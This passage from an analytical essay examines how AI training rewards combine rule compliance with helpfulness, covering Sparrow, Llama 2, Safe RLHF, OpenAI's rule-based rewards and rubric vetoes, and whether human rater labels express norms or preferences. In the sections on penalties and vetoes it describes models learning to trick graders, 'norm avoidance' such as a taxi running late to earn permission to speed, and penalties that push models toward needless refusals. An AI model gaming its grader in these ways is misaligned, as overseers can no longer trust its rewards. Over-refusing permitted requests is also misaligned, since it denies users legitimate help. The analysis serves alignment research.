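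Rubrics that add up separate criteria carry the same risk. A grader that reads the whole rubric and gives one overall score works more like the second group, and Gunjal and colleagues got their best results that way. Buyl and colleagues also build their consensus from separate answers, so some of the choices they count as arbitrary may come from raters who judged the response as a whole.

A stricter verdict isn't necessarily worse, since people may have been too lenient about the school meals, and a developer may prefer a rule that works the same way every time. But a developer who prefers such a rule can't also claim that it reproduces people's judgments of when someone has broken it.

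### Judges, raters and interpretation

Legal philosophers have long argued about what judges do when the rules don't settle a case. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), H. L. A. Hart held that a general rule has a clear core and an uncertain edge. A rule against vehicles in a park plainly covers a car, but it may not cover a toy car. Hart thought that in doubtful cases the law doesn't determine the answer, so the judge has discretion to choose one.

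Ronald Dworkin argued that the law contains principles as well as rules, and that principles still bind a judge when no rule settles a case. A rule either applies or doesn't, while a principle has weight, so it can lose to a stronger principle in one case and still count in the next. His best-known example is an 1889 New York case in which a man who had murdered his grandfather claimed his inheritance under the will. The statute allowed this, but the court refused him because nobody should profit from their own wrong. Dworkin thought the judges had to work out which principle deserved more weight and were not free to decide either way.

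If Hart is right, a rater who faces conflicting principles may reasonably choose either response, whereas for Dworkin one of the choices may be wrong. The priority weights resemble Dworkin's idea that principles have weight, but they measure only how often a principle won, not whether it should have. Judges publish their reasons, and higher courts can overrule them. Buyl and colleagues point out that a rater's choice gets no such review, although training can spread its effects across millions of conversations.

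In *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, Razeghi (2026) draws on hermeneutics, the philosophical study of interpretation, to argue more broadly that even a clearly worded principle leaves open which facts matter, how broadly to read it and how much it weighs against others. Whoever writes the rating instructions or tie-breaking rules, or the raters themselves, must decide these things before the principle can favour one response, and the label records only the outcome. Following the philosopher Hans-Georg Gadamer, Razeghi holds that people work out what a principle requires partly by applying it, so a longer list of principles can't remove the need for judgment.

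This is convincing as a general point. GPT-4o had to interpret "reject cruelty" before it could decide which response followed it better, and Buyl and colleagues admit this. Razeghi also cites the large share of pairs with conflict or indifference, but this is weaker evidence. Two harmless recipes that differ only in length would count as a case of indifference, even though no principle was hard to interpret. Adding a principle about length would remove the indifference. The amount of discretion measured therefore depends heavily on which principles are on the list.

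Razeghi draws a practical conclusion about testing. Faced with a vague request, a language model might ask a question, give a tentative answer or refuse, and these choices are themselves ways of applying a principle. A test that uses ready-made responses can't show which one the model would make. The paper puts a limit on how misleading such a test can be:

| risk in use − risk in the test | ≤ 2 · L · TV(P, Q)

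Risk is the average harm score of the responses, and L is the highest possible score. P is the distribution of prompts with the model's own responses, and Q is the distribution of the same prompts with the test's responses. TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. If harm scores run from 0 to 1 and the distance is 0.3, the formula limits the difference between the two risks to 0.6. Because these scores are never negative, the factor of 2 is unnecessary, and the difference can be at most 0.3. In Buyl and colleagues' test, Llama-3 and Mistral likewise chose between responses that differed from those they would have written.

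Developers can try to leave less to judgment by writing narrower principles, as OpenAI did with its propositions about refusals. Buyl and colleagues point out that specific principles conflict less often but leave more cases uncovered. Broad principles should cover more cases but conflict more often. If a user asks for a one-line answer about a worrying symptom, "be helpful" favours a single line and "avoid harm" favours adding a warning, and the model has to decide which matters more.

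## How the scores are combined, and whether a norm can be outbid

The rules that developers use to combine separate scores look quite different, but for each one we can ask whether a response that breaks a norm can still rank above one that follows it by scoring high enough on something else.

### Weighing a reason and excluding it

In *Practical Reason and Norms* (1975), the legal philosopher Joseph Raz distinguished two ways for one reason to defeat another. Often the stronger reason outweighs the weaker one, but he argued that rules, orders and promises work differently. In one of his examples, Colin has promised his wife that he will consider only their son's interests in decisions about the boy's education. If Colin chooses a certain school, he won't be able to quit his job to write the book he longs to write. The promise gives him a reason to leave the book out of his decision, however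 much he wants to write it, rather than a reason that outweighs the book. Raz called this an exclusionary reason. Its scope can be limited, so a soldier's orders may exclude his own convenience as a reason to disobey, but not the fact that he has been told to commit an atrocity.

A related idea is strict, or lexicographic, priority, in which a second standard matters only between options that do equally well on the first. In the same way, the second letter of a word affects its place in a dictionary only among words with the same first letter. John Rawls used such an order in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) to put basic liberties ahead of economic gains. If Colin merely gave his son's interests strict priority, the book could still decide between two schools that were equally good for the boy, whereas under the promise it couldn't.

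Raising the helpfulness score of a norm-breaking response to its maximum shows whether a combination rule lets helpfulness outweigh the norm. If the response then ranks above one that follows the norm, the rule only weighs the norm against helpfulness. If it still ranks below, the norm has priority. If helpfulness makes no difference even between two equally safe responses, the rule excludes helpfulness. The formulas below are the developers' own, but the scores in the worked examples are invented.

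### Products and sums

Sparrow ranks its candidate responses by multiplying a preference factor by a compliance score, so a compliance score of zero would make the total zero. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* defines the compliance score as a geometric mean. DeepMind multiplied the compliance probabilities for all n rules and took the nth root, so a low probability on one rule lowers the score less than it would in a plain product.

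Suppose 23 rules enter the score. One candidate gives medical advice, so its compliance probability is 0.1 for that rule and 1 for the other 22:

compliance = 0.1^(1/23) ≈ 0.905

If the candidate is one point above the average preference score, its preference factor is σ(1), or about 0.73, and its total is 0.73 × 0.905 ≈ 0.66. An average candidate that follows every rule gets 0.50 × 1 = 0.50, so the medical advice wins. It would lose only if the rule model's estimate of its chance of compliance were below about 0.00016. Without the root, it would have scored 0.07 and lost.

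Each rule that a developer adds makes the others count for less. With five rules instead of 23, the same candidate would score 0.46 and lose.

DeepMind trained Sparrow with reinforcement learning on the sum of the preference score and the average rule score, after normalising each with its running mean and standard deviation. If the compliance probability for one of 23 rules falls from 1 to 0.1, the average falls by 0.039. When the average has a standard deviation of 0.04, this lowers the normalised rule score by about one, and a preference score one standard deviation higher makes up for it. If Sparrow's responses become more uniform and the standard deviation falls to 0.02, the same violation lowers the score by about two. The penalty for breaking a rule therefore depends on how much the rule scores of other responses vary, and nobody sets it directly.

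OpenAI's rule-based rewards are also a sum, but Mu and colleagues fit the weights so that bad responses lose. Suppose the helpful-only reward model gives a forbidden response 3 and a refusal 1. The loss for this pair is zero only if the refusal leads by at least 1 in total:

1 + rule score of refusal ≥ 3 + rule score of forbidden response + 1

The two rule scores must therefore differ by at least 3. If they are 3 and 0, the refusal wins by 4 to 3. The weights are high enough for the examples OpenAI used to fit them, but they don't change if the language model later produces a forbidden response with a higher helpful-only score. If that score is 4.5, the forbidden response wins by 4.5 to 4.

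The reward for safe-completions, OpenAI's later method, multiplies helpfulness by safety without taking a root. A response with a serious violation has a safety score of 0, so its reward is 0 however helpful it is. A response with a minor violation can still score higher than a fully safe one. For example, a helpfulness of 1 and a safety score of 0.5 give a reward of 0.5, while a fully safe response with a helpfulness of 0.4 gets 0.4.

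A weighted rubric also adds up scores, but over more terms. Suppose a rubric for a question about chest pain has 20 criteria with equal weights, and one requires the response to tell the user to call an ambulance. A response that meets this criterion and 12 others scores 13/20 = 0.65. A response that never mentions an ambulance but meets 17 other criteria scores 0.85. If the developer triples the weight of the ambulance criterion, the scores become 0.68 and 0.77, so the response that wrongly omits the ambulance still scores higher.

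*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports a similar experiment with medical rubrics. The researchers tripled the weight of critical criteria, gave no weight to formatting and duplicate criteria, and penalised needless tests. The model trained with these changes scored 25.3 for appropriateness, which measures whether a response gets the main decision right. The model trained with the original weights scored 26.0.

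If the ambulance criterion had more weight than the other 19 combined, no response could make up for missing it, so a weighted sum of yes-or-no verdicts can give one criterion strict priority over the rest. But if a rubric had several critical criteria, a response could still make up for missing one by meeting another.

### Switching from one score to another

On prompts that Meta tagged as risky, Llama 2's reward depends on the safety score alone. This is close to exclusion in Raz's sense, but only for tagged prompts. Helpfulness can't make up for a lack of safety or decide between two equally safe responses, so a curt refusal may score as well as a careful, useful answer.

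On an untagged prompt, the safety score replaces the helpfulness score only when it is below 0.15. Suppose an unsafe response has a safety score of 0.14, and a safe but nearly useless one has a helpfulness score of 0.10. The unsafe response gets 0.14 and the safe one gets 0.10, so the unsafe one ranks higher. The two numbers come from different models and measure different things, but the formula compares them as if they were on the same scale. (Meta's later rescaling doesn't change their order.)

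That case requires a very unhelpful alternative. There is a bigger gap just above the threshold. If the unsafe response had a helpfulness score of 0.90, raising its safety score to 0.16 would increase its reward from 0.14 to 0.90. A language model trained on this reward can therefore gain a lot by making an unsafe response look slightly safer.

### Limits on an average

Safe RLHF limits the average cost, so very safe responses can offset a harmful one. Suppose nine responses have a cost of −2 each and one has a cost of +5. The average is (−18 + 5) / 10 = −1.3, which meets a limit of zero. This batch would fail the stricter limit of −3, which Dai and colleagues used in later rounds, but nine responses at −4 and one at +5 would meet it, with an average of −3.1.

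Peng, Guo and colleagues call this "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024). In one experiment, they started with a language model whose average cost was below the limit, although nearly half of its responses were unsafe. Further training under that limit didn't make the model safer, because it already met the limit.

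Their own method replaces each cost C with max(C, 0), so a very safe response counts as zero and can't offset a harmful one. The first batch of ten now averages 5/10 = 0.5, above the limit of zero, and the average stays above zero as long as any response is unsafe. Safe responses are scored on helpfulness alone, while unsafe ones also incur a penalty. With this change, the number of unsafe responses fell during training.

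The position of the maximum in the formula matters. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* also uses one, but applies it to the average:

penalty = λ · max( average cost − limit, 0 )

Costs here run from 0 to 1. If nine responses each have a cost of 0.05 and one has a cost of 0.95, the average is 0.14, so a limit of 0.2 triggers no penalty. The paper acknowledges that this enforces safety only on average, and argues that a limit on every single response would make training brittle. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* makes it more certain that a limit on expected harm holds, but that limit still applies to the average rather than to each response.

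A limit can also turn back into a weighted term in the score. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* starts with a constraint on cost, uses a small calibration set to estimate one multiplier for it, and then scores each response by a weighted sum of reward and cost. Enough helpfulness in an individual response can therefore outweigh its cost.

### Vetoes and strict priority

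Several methods from 2025 and 2026 try to rule out such trades. *CARE* (2026) multiplies the ordinary rubric reward by 1 for each hard constraint the response meets and by 0 for each one it violates, so a single violation makes the whole reward zero. In *V-Rubrics* (2026), which deals with questions about images, a confirmed pitfall cancels the credit for a correct final answer and for the other criteria.

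Yu and colleagues sort criteria into essential and additional ones. The reward is zero if a response fails any essential criterion or only partly meets two or more of them. Otherwise the reward is the weighted sum, so additional criteria matter only if the response passes this test.

Whether a response passes this gate depends partly on the other responses' scores, because Yu and colleagues first stretch the scores within each group of responses to the same prompt. Suppose three responses score 0.4, 0.6 and 1.0 on an essential criterion, and the threshold for stretching is 0.5. The scores become 0, 0.33 and 1, and the middle response now fails because its score is below 0.5. If the weakest response had scored 0.5, the middle one would have kept its 0.6 and counted as partly meeting the criterion.

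*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) gives an example of strict priority in the full sense, using a self-driving taxi. For each action, the taxi learns one estimate of the violations it will lead to and another of the reward, and never adds the two together.

| Action | Violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Stop on the road to pick up the customer | −1 | 100 |
| Drive to a parking spot at 30 km/h | 0 | 40 |
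| Drive there at 50 km/h | 0 | 60 |
| Drive there at 70 km/h | −1 | 80 |

The taxi first keeps only the actions with the least expected violation, which are driving at 30 and driving at 50. It then picks driving at 50 because that has the higher reward. Even a reward of a million for stopping on the road wouldn't change the choice. If every available action breaks a norm, the taxi still acts, and picks from those with the least expected violation.

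Strict priority works badly with imprecise estimates. As Alcaraz points out, two learned values such as 0.999 and 0.998 may differ only because training hasn't finished, but a strict order would discard the second option regardless of its reward. The thesis therefore adds a tolerance. Suppose three actions have violation values of 0, −0.2 and −1, and rewards of 10, 15 and 20. Strict priority selects the first. With a tolerance of 0.3, the second action also remains eligible and is selected for its higher reward. The tolerance keeps small estimation errors from ruling out an action, but it also lets the agent accept a small expected violation in exchange for more reward.

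*SPA* (2025) puts harmlessness strictly before helpfulness. The traditional procedure is to fully optimise one and then the other, but the paper rejects this as infeasible for a language model. Instead, it builds preference pairs that strictly follow the order and trains the model on them. The finished model may still not always follow the order, because training on preferences only makes the better response more likely.

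Strict rules can also leave a model with too little to learn from. Many training methods compare several responses to the same prompt, and if all of them earn the same reward, training has no response to favor. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tested merging each rubric into one all-or-nothing group, and in about two thirds of the sets of responses, every response received the same reward. A sum gives partial credit, which helps a model that can't yet meet the whole standard.

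The table compares the main systems, with the rubrics of Yu and colleagues as an example of a gate.

| System | What it treats as a norm | Who or what judges it | What happens in a conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparrow | 23 written rules | Reward model trained on participants' verdicts | A well-liked violation can win |
| Llama 2, tagged prompts | Meta's safety guidelines | Reward model trained on raters' choices and safety labels | Helpfulness doesn't count |
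| Llama 2, other prompts | The same guidelines | The same reward model | A violation can win, especially above the 0.15 threshold |
| Safe RLHF | No risk in any of 14 categories of harm | Cost model trained on raters' rankings and labels | A violation can win if the average cost stays within the limit |
| HelpSteer2 | Nothing as such, though correctness has the largest weight | Reward model trained on raters' scores | High ratings offset low ones |
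| OpenAI's rule-based rewards | Content and behaviour policies | Language model answering yes-or-no questions | A violation can win if it is helpful enough |
| OpenAI's safe-completions | Content policy | Safety score from 0 to 1 | A minor violation can win, a serious one earns nothing |
| Weighted rubric | Criteria for each prompt | Language model | Easy criteria can offset an essential one |
| Gated rubric | Essential criteria for each prompt | Program or language model | The reward is zero |

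### Whether a large enough penalty amounts to a prohibition

A developer might reply that this matters little in practice, because even in a plain sum, violating a norm always lowers the total if the penalty is larger than anything the response could gain from the violation. The legal philosopher Stephen Perry made a similar point about Raz's theory, arguing that a rule may change how much weight a person gives to other reasons without excluding them altogether.

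*Certifiable Safe RLHF* includes a theorem to this effect. Suppose helpfulness scores run from 0 to R_max, and the developer can tolerate an average cost that exceeds the limit by ε. The penalty weight is then large enough if

λ ≥ R_max / ε

The most a model can gain in helpfulness by exceeding the limit is R_max, and it loses λ for each unit of excess. It therefore never gains by exceeding the limit by more than R_max / λ. With scores up to 10 and a tolerance of 0.01, λ has to be at least 1,000. (The paper also allows scores down to −R_max. That doubles the possible gain, so the penalty would have to be twice as large.)

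The argument is valid, but it assumes that helpfulness scores have a maximum and that training finds the best possible model. Scores from a Bradley–Terry reward model have no built-in maximum. The researchers use a moderate fixed penalty in their experiments and don't calculate R_max, so they can't use the theorem to work out how large the remaining violation could be.

There is some evidence that giving the right standard a heavy weight helps. In another experiment, *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* added a criterion for whether the response is direct, keeps to the question and suits the user. Its weight was between a fifth and a half of the total for all the other criteria. Appropriateness rose from 26.0 to about 34.2 with the ordinary weighted sum, and from 36.8 to about 43.2 with ProRubric, the paper's grouped criteria. The better result was still about 11 points below the untrained model's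 54.1.

The larger difficulty is that a penalty depends on what the classifier detects, which may differ from what the response does. If a classifier never detects a kind of violation, the expected penalty for it is zero, however large its weight. Sparrow's training didn't reduce violations of the rules on stereotypes, insults, microaggressions, and medical and legal advice. To protect raters' wellbeing, DeepMind had collected fewer labels for these rules, and it suspects that the lack of data is one reason. A heavier penalty would have done little to reduce violations that the rule model didn't detect.

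False alarms cause the opposite problem. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* gives an example in which a novelist asks how a character could realistically pick a lock. The response is that this isn't possible without a lockpick, and that one should call a locksmith or wait. Safe RLHF's cost model gives this harmless reply a score of 0.80, and any score above zero counts as unsafe.

Suppose a useful answer is worth one point more than a refusal, and the classifier wrongly flags 2% of useful answers. With a penalty of 10, the expected loss from false alarms is 0.2 points, so answering still scores higher than refusing. With a penalty of 100, the expected loss is 2 points, so refusing scores higher. Any penalty above 50 has this effect. Dai and colleagues' fixed weights of 5, 10 and 100 likewise reduced helpfulness too much. Safe RLHF's adjustable penalty avoids this by falling once the average harmfulness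 score is low enough, but then it no longer works like a prohibition.

Optimisation makes classifier errors worse. Yu and colleagues observe that a grader's mistakes only add noise when it scores a fixed set of responses, but during reinforcement learning any systematic mistake becomes an incentive. A typical run in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* produces 153,600 responses, from 300 steps with 64 prompts per step and 8 responses per prompt. If one response in a thousand breaks a norm undetected and gets a higher reward as a result, training reinforces about 150 such responses, and each one makes the next more likely.

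Scoring can fail to enforce a norm even when breaking it earns no more than following it. *MetaRubric* describes a grader that gives a vague statement the same credit as the specific action a criterion requires. Both responses then earn the same reward for that criterion, so training doesn't favor the one that meets it, and repeated errors of this kind can reinforce the vague statements.

A weakness in a reward can show up quickly in training. When the researchers retrained a medical model on the weighted sum, its appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9 within 50 steps. A penalty for drifting from the starting model prevented the decline only when it was strong enough to keep the model from learning much.

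A veto has the same weakness, and it increases the reward for deceiving the grader. In the chest-pain rubric, a response that tricks the grader into accepting a missing referral gains 1/20 of the reward under equal weights. If the referral is a hard condition, the same trick can raise the reward from zero to 0.90. A model may also learn to escape a norm without technically breaking it, which Alcaraz calls norm avoidance and compares to reward hacking. For example, a taxi that is allowed to speed when its customer is late could learn to run late.

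Strict rules therefore make most sense for violations that are easy to detect. Yu and colleagues give a reward of zero to responses that repeat themselves endlessly or mix languages, and a grader will rarely be wrong about either. It is much harder to decide whether a paragraph about a rash counts as medical advice. If medical advice were vetoed, a good answer would get no reward whenever the grader mistook it for medical advice.

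## Does separate scoring concede that feedback training always applied norms?

Once developers score broken rules separately, the older preference labels start to look different. OpenAI's raters had guidelines about truthfulness and harm when they ranked responses, so perhaps they were applying norms all along, and the developers who later split the score were in effect admitting it. The argument has four steps:

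1. In a split system, raters judge responses against stated standards, such as a rule against medical advice.
2. In the older systems, developers gave raters similar standards but recorded only which response they chose.
3. What kind of judgment a rater makes depends on the standard they apply, whatever form the record takes.
4. So the older labels were norm judgments too.

The third step assumes that raters applied the standards they had, but a rater can read a standard and then choose on some other basis.

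### Zhi-Xuan and colleagues on what raters judge

The strongest source for this view is *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, in which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues criticise what they call the preferentist approach. This approach treats human values as preferences and counts an AI system as aligned when it satisfies them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that the concept of a preference leaves out too much to represent human values. A preference can be a disposition to choose something, a liking for it, or a judgment that it is better overall, and none of these includes the person's reasons.

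A rater is usually not the person who needed the response, and the developer typically asks which response is more helpful or less harmful, not which one the rater would enjoy. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore read the labels in RLHF as judgments of how good a response is of its kind. On their account, if the labels express preferences at all, those preferences derive from standards such as harmlessness, and the model learns to approximate those standards. RLHF would then already align models with the norms for a role, such as that of an assistant, even though developers describe it as alignment with human preferences. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) adopts the same reading.

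Zhi-Xuan and colleagues support the claim about the older labels, but they don't argue from split reward models. They mention separate models for separate values only briefly, as a way to weight those values differently in different contexts. The idea that splitting amounts to a concession therefore needs a separate argument.

They also describe raters as judging whether an output complies with a standard, but a comparison can't show that. At most, the older labels recorded which response came closer to a standard, and this weaker claim is the one worth testing.

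### What developers asked raters to do

OpenAI's instructions for InstructGPT fit the argument well. For the final evaluations, Ouyang and colleagues told raters to put the more truthful and harmless response first in most cases. The more helpful one should win only if it was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and not about a high-stakes matter such as therapy or a loan application. This is a combination rule in words, which raters had to carry out in their heads. (For training data, OpenAI put helpfulness first.)

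In borderline cases, raters had to ask themselves which output they would "rather receive from a customer assistant". The question is about preference, but it ties that preference to a role, much as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest.

ChatGPT's raters worked from guidelines too. OpenAI's *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (2023) gives two examples of these guidelines, one specific ("do not complete requests for illegal content") and one broad ("avoid taking a position on controversial topics"). The guidelines told raters not to favour any political group, and OpenAI called any bias that emerged anyway a bug. If OpenAI had been collecting raters' own preferences, a political lean among them would have been part of the result rather than a bug.

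Anthropic's 2022 project fits less well because its raters answered questions about helpfulness and harm but mostly decided for themselves what those words meant.

Critics can also point to work from before chat assistants, when raters got so little guidance that they seemed free to follow their own taste. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues had contractors compare one- to two-second clips of simulated robots and Atari games. The contractors were given a sentence or two about each task, spent an average of three to five seconds on each pair, and had to choose the clip "in which better things happen".

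The descriptions were short but strict. For a hopping robot, the first priority was movement to the right, and the height of its centre broke ties. In the racing game Enduro, contractors normally had to favour overtaking as many cars as possible, but in one variant they had to favour staying level with the other cars. A clip full of overtaking should therefore win under the first description and lose under the second, whatever the contractor's own taste. One sentence was enough to set such a standard, though it was only a standard for doing a task well.

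The objection is stronger against *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). Raters chose the best of four summaries, or the best of four continuations of a passage from a book. For the continuations, they looked for one that was "positive and happy" or "vividly descriptive". The researchers acknowledge that these instructions didn't completely define the task, because raters also learned from about 50 comparisons the researchers had labelled.

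People can learn an unwritten standard from examples, but the raters here learned it only in part. The researchers agreed with one another on about 60% of the four-way choices, where guessing would give 25%. They agreed with raters on 38% of the choices for positive continuations and 46% for summaries of Reddit posts. Agreement with raters was therefore 13 points above chance on the first task and 21 on the second, compared with about 35 among the researchers.

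### Whether raters applied the standards

Sparrow is the obvious counterexample, since training on preferences alone made it break more rules. Defenders of the argument can reply that many of its raters had never learned the rules. They can also point out that a model trained on OpenAI's human safety labels refused too many safe requests, although the raters hadn't favoured needless refusals.

The reply about Sparrow's raters is convincing, but it implies that feedback training didn't always apply the developer's norms. If the content of a label depends on what the rater has learned, then training applied those norms only where someone had taught them to the raters, and to the extent that the raters learned them.

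InstructGPT provides some indirect evidence about how well it worked. Ouyang and colleagues divided their raters into five groups, trained reward models on four groups and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the choices of the raters they were trained on 72.4% of the time, and those of the remaining group 69.6% of the time. Guessing gives 50%, so the models kept about seven eighths of their advantage over chance with new raters. They had therefore mostly learned preferences that the raters shared. Those could have come from shared guidelines, or from similar tastes in a small team of mostly English-speaking contractors.

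Some standards are also too hard to apply. OpenAI's raters at first marked whether a response was "potentially harmful", but that took too much speculation about how someone would use the text. OpenAI replaced the question with narrower ones, such as whether a response denigrated a protected class or was inappropriate for a customer assistant. So even a system with one overall score needed separate, narrower questions to evaluate harm.

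Raters may also have been neither expressing a preference nor applying a norm. Ghafouri and colleagues sort raters' answers into four kinds: genuine preferences, preferences formed on the spot, answers with no attitude behind them, and artefacts of the measurement. To tell them apart, they suggest asking the same question again later, rewording it, or changing the order of the options. An answer that changes under these tests is poor evidence that the rater had a firm preference, and equally poor evidence that the rater was applying a norm.

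An answer that stays the same through the changes could still reflect either a norm or a taste. As Ghafouri and colleagues point out, someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will look consistent even if the developer meant something else. A better way to tell them apart would be to reverse the guideline and see whether the choices reverse too, as they should have in Enduro. Ouyang and colleagues likewise call for more study of how different instructions affect the labels.

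### What split systems leave to preference

Most developers kept a score for something closer to overall preference, though they could have replaced all their labels with rule checks if they thought the labels were all norm judgments. Sparrow has a preference model, Llama 2 has a helpfulness model, and OpenAI adds its rule-based rewards to a helpful-only score. Even graders with a detailed rubric did best when they gave one overall score at the end.

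A defender can answer that these scores also follow standards. Meta and NVIDIA gave raters guidelines for helpfulness too, so the raters' labels are in a sense judgments of how good a response is. This answer doesn't work for Sparrow, whose raters chose the response they liked most.

A model of decision-making from Zhi-Xuan and colleagues helps explain a more stubborn problem. They suggest that people first evaluate their options on several standards, then weigh the results against one another where they can, and then decide. A split system collects raters' evaluations and weighs them with the developer's formula. In an unsplit system, the rater does all three steps, and the label records only the decision.

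Suppose two raters agree that response A is more truthful and response B more helpful, but one picks A and the other picks B because they weigh truth and helpfulness differently. Their labels contradict each other even though both raters have applied the developer's standards correctly. OpenAI's rule for trade-offs narrowed this freedom, but its last instruction was for raters to use their best judgment. Raters can therefore apply the developer's standards with their own weights, so "norm judgment" is at best a partial description of these labels. This freedom to choose weights is one reason Buyl and colleagues found so much discretion in preference data.

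### Splitting for accuracy and control

Developers had practical reasons to split the score. DeepMind's raters agreed more about specific rules than about harm in general, and OpenAI wanted to correct refusals without collecting new labels each time. In its 2023 post on ChatGPT, OpenAI said it was building on rule-based rewards and Constitutional AI to make fine-tuning "more understandable and controllable". These reasons don't concern what earlier labels contained, so it seems odd to call separate scoring a concession.

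The reply is that a developer's motive for scoring rules and attributes separately doesn't show whether feedback training already applied norms. If a bakery replaces its measuring cups with scales, it wants more accurate amounts of flour, which it was already measuring. But if it buys an oven thermometer, it may never have measured the temperature before. Both purchases improve control, but only the scales are a better way to do something the bakery already did.

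For OpenAI's rule-based rewards, Mu and colleagues found that a grader could use the instructions for human raters almost unchanged, so it was scoring what raters had already been asked to judge. Sparrow's rule model is closer to a new measurement, since DeepMind asked raters a new question and got answers that the preference labels hadn't supplied. In each case, the evidence for whether earlier feedback applied the same norms is the overlap between the old instructions and the new rules, and the decision to score the rules separately adds little.

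### Whether a norm is just the guideline author's preference

A preferentist could accept that raters followed guidelines and still deny that anything beyond preference was involved, because whoever follows OpenAI's guidelines is serving OpenAI's preferences. Ouyang and colleagues come close to this view when they write that "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers". Their reason is that they wrote the instructions and answered questions about edge cases in a shared chat room. On this view, a norm is what the people who wrote the guidelines want, and the preferentist description of RLHF was right, except perhaps about whose preferences it served.

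Much of the dispute then disappears, because both sides now agree that the labels don't simply reflect what raters like. The mathematics is also the same whether or not raters applied norms, since the loss depends only on which response won. This explains why *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) still lists RLHF as a preference-based method, since raters may have applied norms but the ranking used in training doesn't record their reasons.

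A guideline and a record of preferences still differ in what counts as a mistake. Suppose the person who wrote "avoid taking a position on controversial topics" compares two responses about nuclear power. One sets out the arguments, and the other argues for the side the writer favours. The writer enjoys the partisan response and picks it. That choice is wrong under the guideline. If the guideline only recorded its writer's preferences, it is hard to see why the choice would be a mistake rather than an update to the record.

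The preferentist can plausibly say that the author has a considered preference for neutrality and that this choice was a lapse, but a ranking doesn't show which preferences are considered and which are lapses. Edelman and colleagues raise this objection to attempts to correct preferences in general. Some economists exclude choices made under addiction, and others ask what people would want with full information. Somebody still has to decide what counts as full information, and that is a normative judgment that doesn't come from the preferences themselves.

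The two views also differ over what a developer owes to people who object to a norm. Users who dislike a norm can ask whether it is fair and expect a reason. If the norm is only OpenAI's preference, the only reason OpenAI can give is that it wants the norm. So the preferentist reply explains well where the standard in many labels came from, but it gives other people little reason to accept that standard.

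### Coyne's three roles for raters

Coyne avoids the choice between norm and preference by asking what a rater's judgment is for. He distinguishes three roles:

- **Extension.** Raters stand in for the designers and answer as the designers would if they had the time. When the two disagree, the designers can simply overrule the raters.
- **Evidence.** Raters provide information that the designers lack, either about a fact or about what a community thinks. When they disagree, the designers have a reason to doubt their own view.
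- **Authority.** Raters have some right to decide, as representatives of the public. Their decision gives the designers a reason to act even if it doesn't change the designers' minds.

Each role calls for different raters and different checks. If a company wants raters to extend its own judgment, it should hire people who agree with it and test them against its own answers. Coyne puts InstructGPT in this category, partly because OpenAI tended to reject applicants who agreed with its researchers less than 75% of the time. If the company wants evidence about facts, it should hire people who know the subject. If it wants to give raters authority, it needs a random or representative sample and has to accept in advance that their decisions will count. Hiring for agreement would defeat that purpose, so the same raters can't both extend a company's judgment and hold authority over it.

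The same label can play any of these roles. One of Sparrow's rules forbids financial advice. Suppose a user asks whether to fix their mortgage rate, and the response is that most people in their position do. Seven of ten raters mark the rule as broken, but the designers think the response is fine. The last column shows the probability of a violation that the rule model should then learn to predict.

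| Role of the raters | What the designers should do | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Extension | Overrule the raters and clarify the instructions | 0 |
| Evidence about whether this is advice | Reconsider, and probably side with the majority | 1 |
| Evidence about what the community thinks | Record how opinion divides | 0.7 |
| Authority, by majority rule | Accept the decision, even if they still disagree | 1 |

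When raters give evidence about a fact, the majority deserves some trust. Suppose each rater is right 60% of the time, independently of the others, and both answers were equally likely beforehand. Then the odds that a seven-to-three majority is right are (0.6 / 0.4)⁴, or about 5 to 1. If the raters are only standing in for the designers, the same split shows that the instructions were unclear.

Coyne classifies Sparrow's rule labels as evidence, because asking whether a response breaks a rule suggests that there is something objective to detect. That inference seems hasty, since DeepMind wrote the rules and a company can ask the same question of people it intends to overrule. Whether a label serves as evidence depends on what the designers do when they disagree with it, and the wording of the question doesn't reveal that. So even when a label is clearly a norm judgment, that doesn't establish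 whose norm it applies.

Coyne advises breaking annotation into separate dimensions and choosing the raters' role in each. Companies could decide on tone themselves, since the product is theirs, and use raters to extend their judgment. Raters with relevant knowledge could provide evidence about a drug dose, and a broader group could do so about what people find offensive. Coyne would give a representative group authority over politically controversial questions.

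Coyne thinks InstructGPT's instructions left it unclear which of these jobs raters were doing. The raters don't seem to have been confused, since all 19 who answered a voluntary survey agreed that the instructions made their task clear. But people can be sure of their task without having asked whose idea of harm they are applying.

Coyne also worries that a company could present its raters as independent judges while selecting and correcting them until they agree with it. The raters would then seem partly to blame for a harmful response, even though the company had kept control. Separate pipelines with declared roles would make that control harder to hide.

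One problem with the proposal is that some qualities are hard to separate. Coyne cites HelpSteer to show that helpfulness divides into several attributes, but in HelpSteer2 the ratings for helpfulness and correctness were very closely correlated. Coyne also leaves open how to weight dimensions that conflict. He points out that any single reward already contains such weights, and that designers can ask whether raters should set them by extension, evidence or authority. In the systems built so far, developers have mostly chosen the formula for combining scores themselves.

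### Developers' intentions, raters' judgments and the right target

The concession argument conflates three claims: that developers intended labels to reflect norms, that raters applied those norms, and that AI systems ought to follow norms instead of preferences. Someone can accept any one of these and reject the other two.

OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024) states that the first draft of its rules for model behaviour reflected documentation the company had already been using, and that OpenAI planned to use the draft as guidelines for people working on RLHF. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) states that the company trains its models to align to the document's principles, though its released models did not yet fully reflect them.

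Scoring a rule separately is further evidence that a developer wants its model to follow that rule, because the developer would otherwise have little reason to build the score. But it only shows what the developer wanted when it split the score. The instructions that raters received are much better evidence of what it wanted in earlier years.

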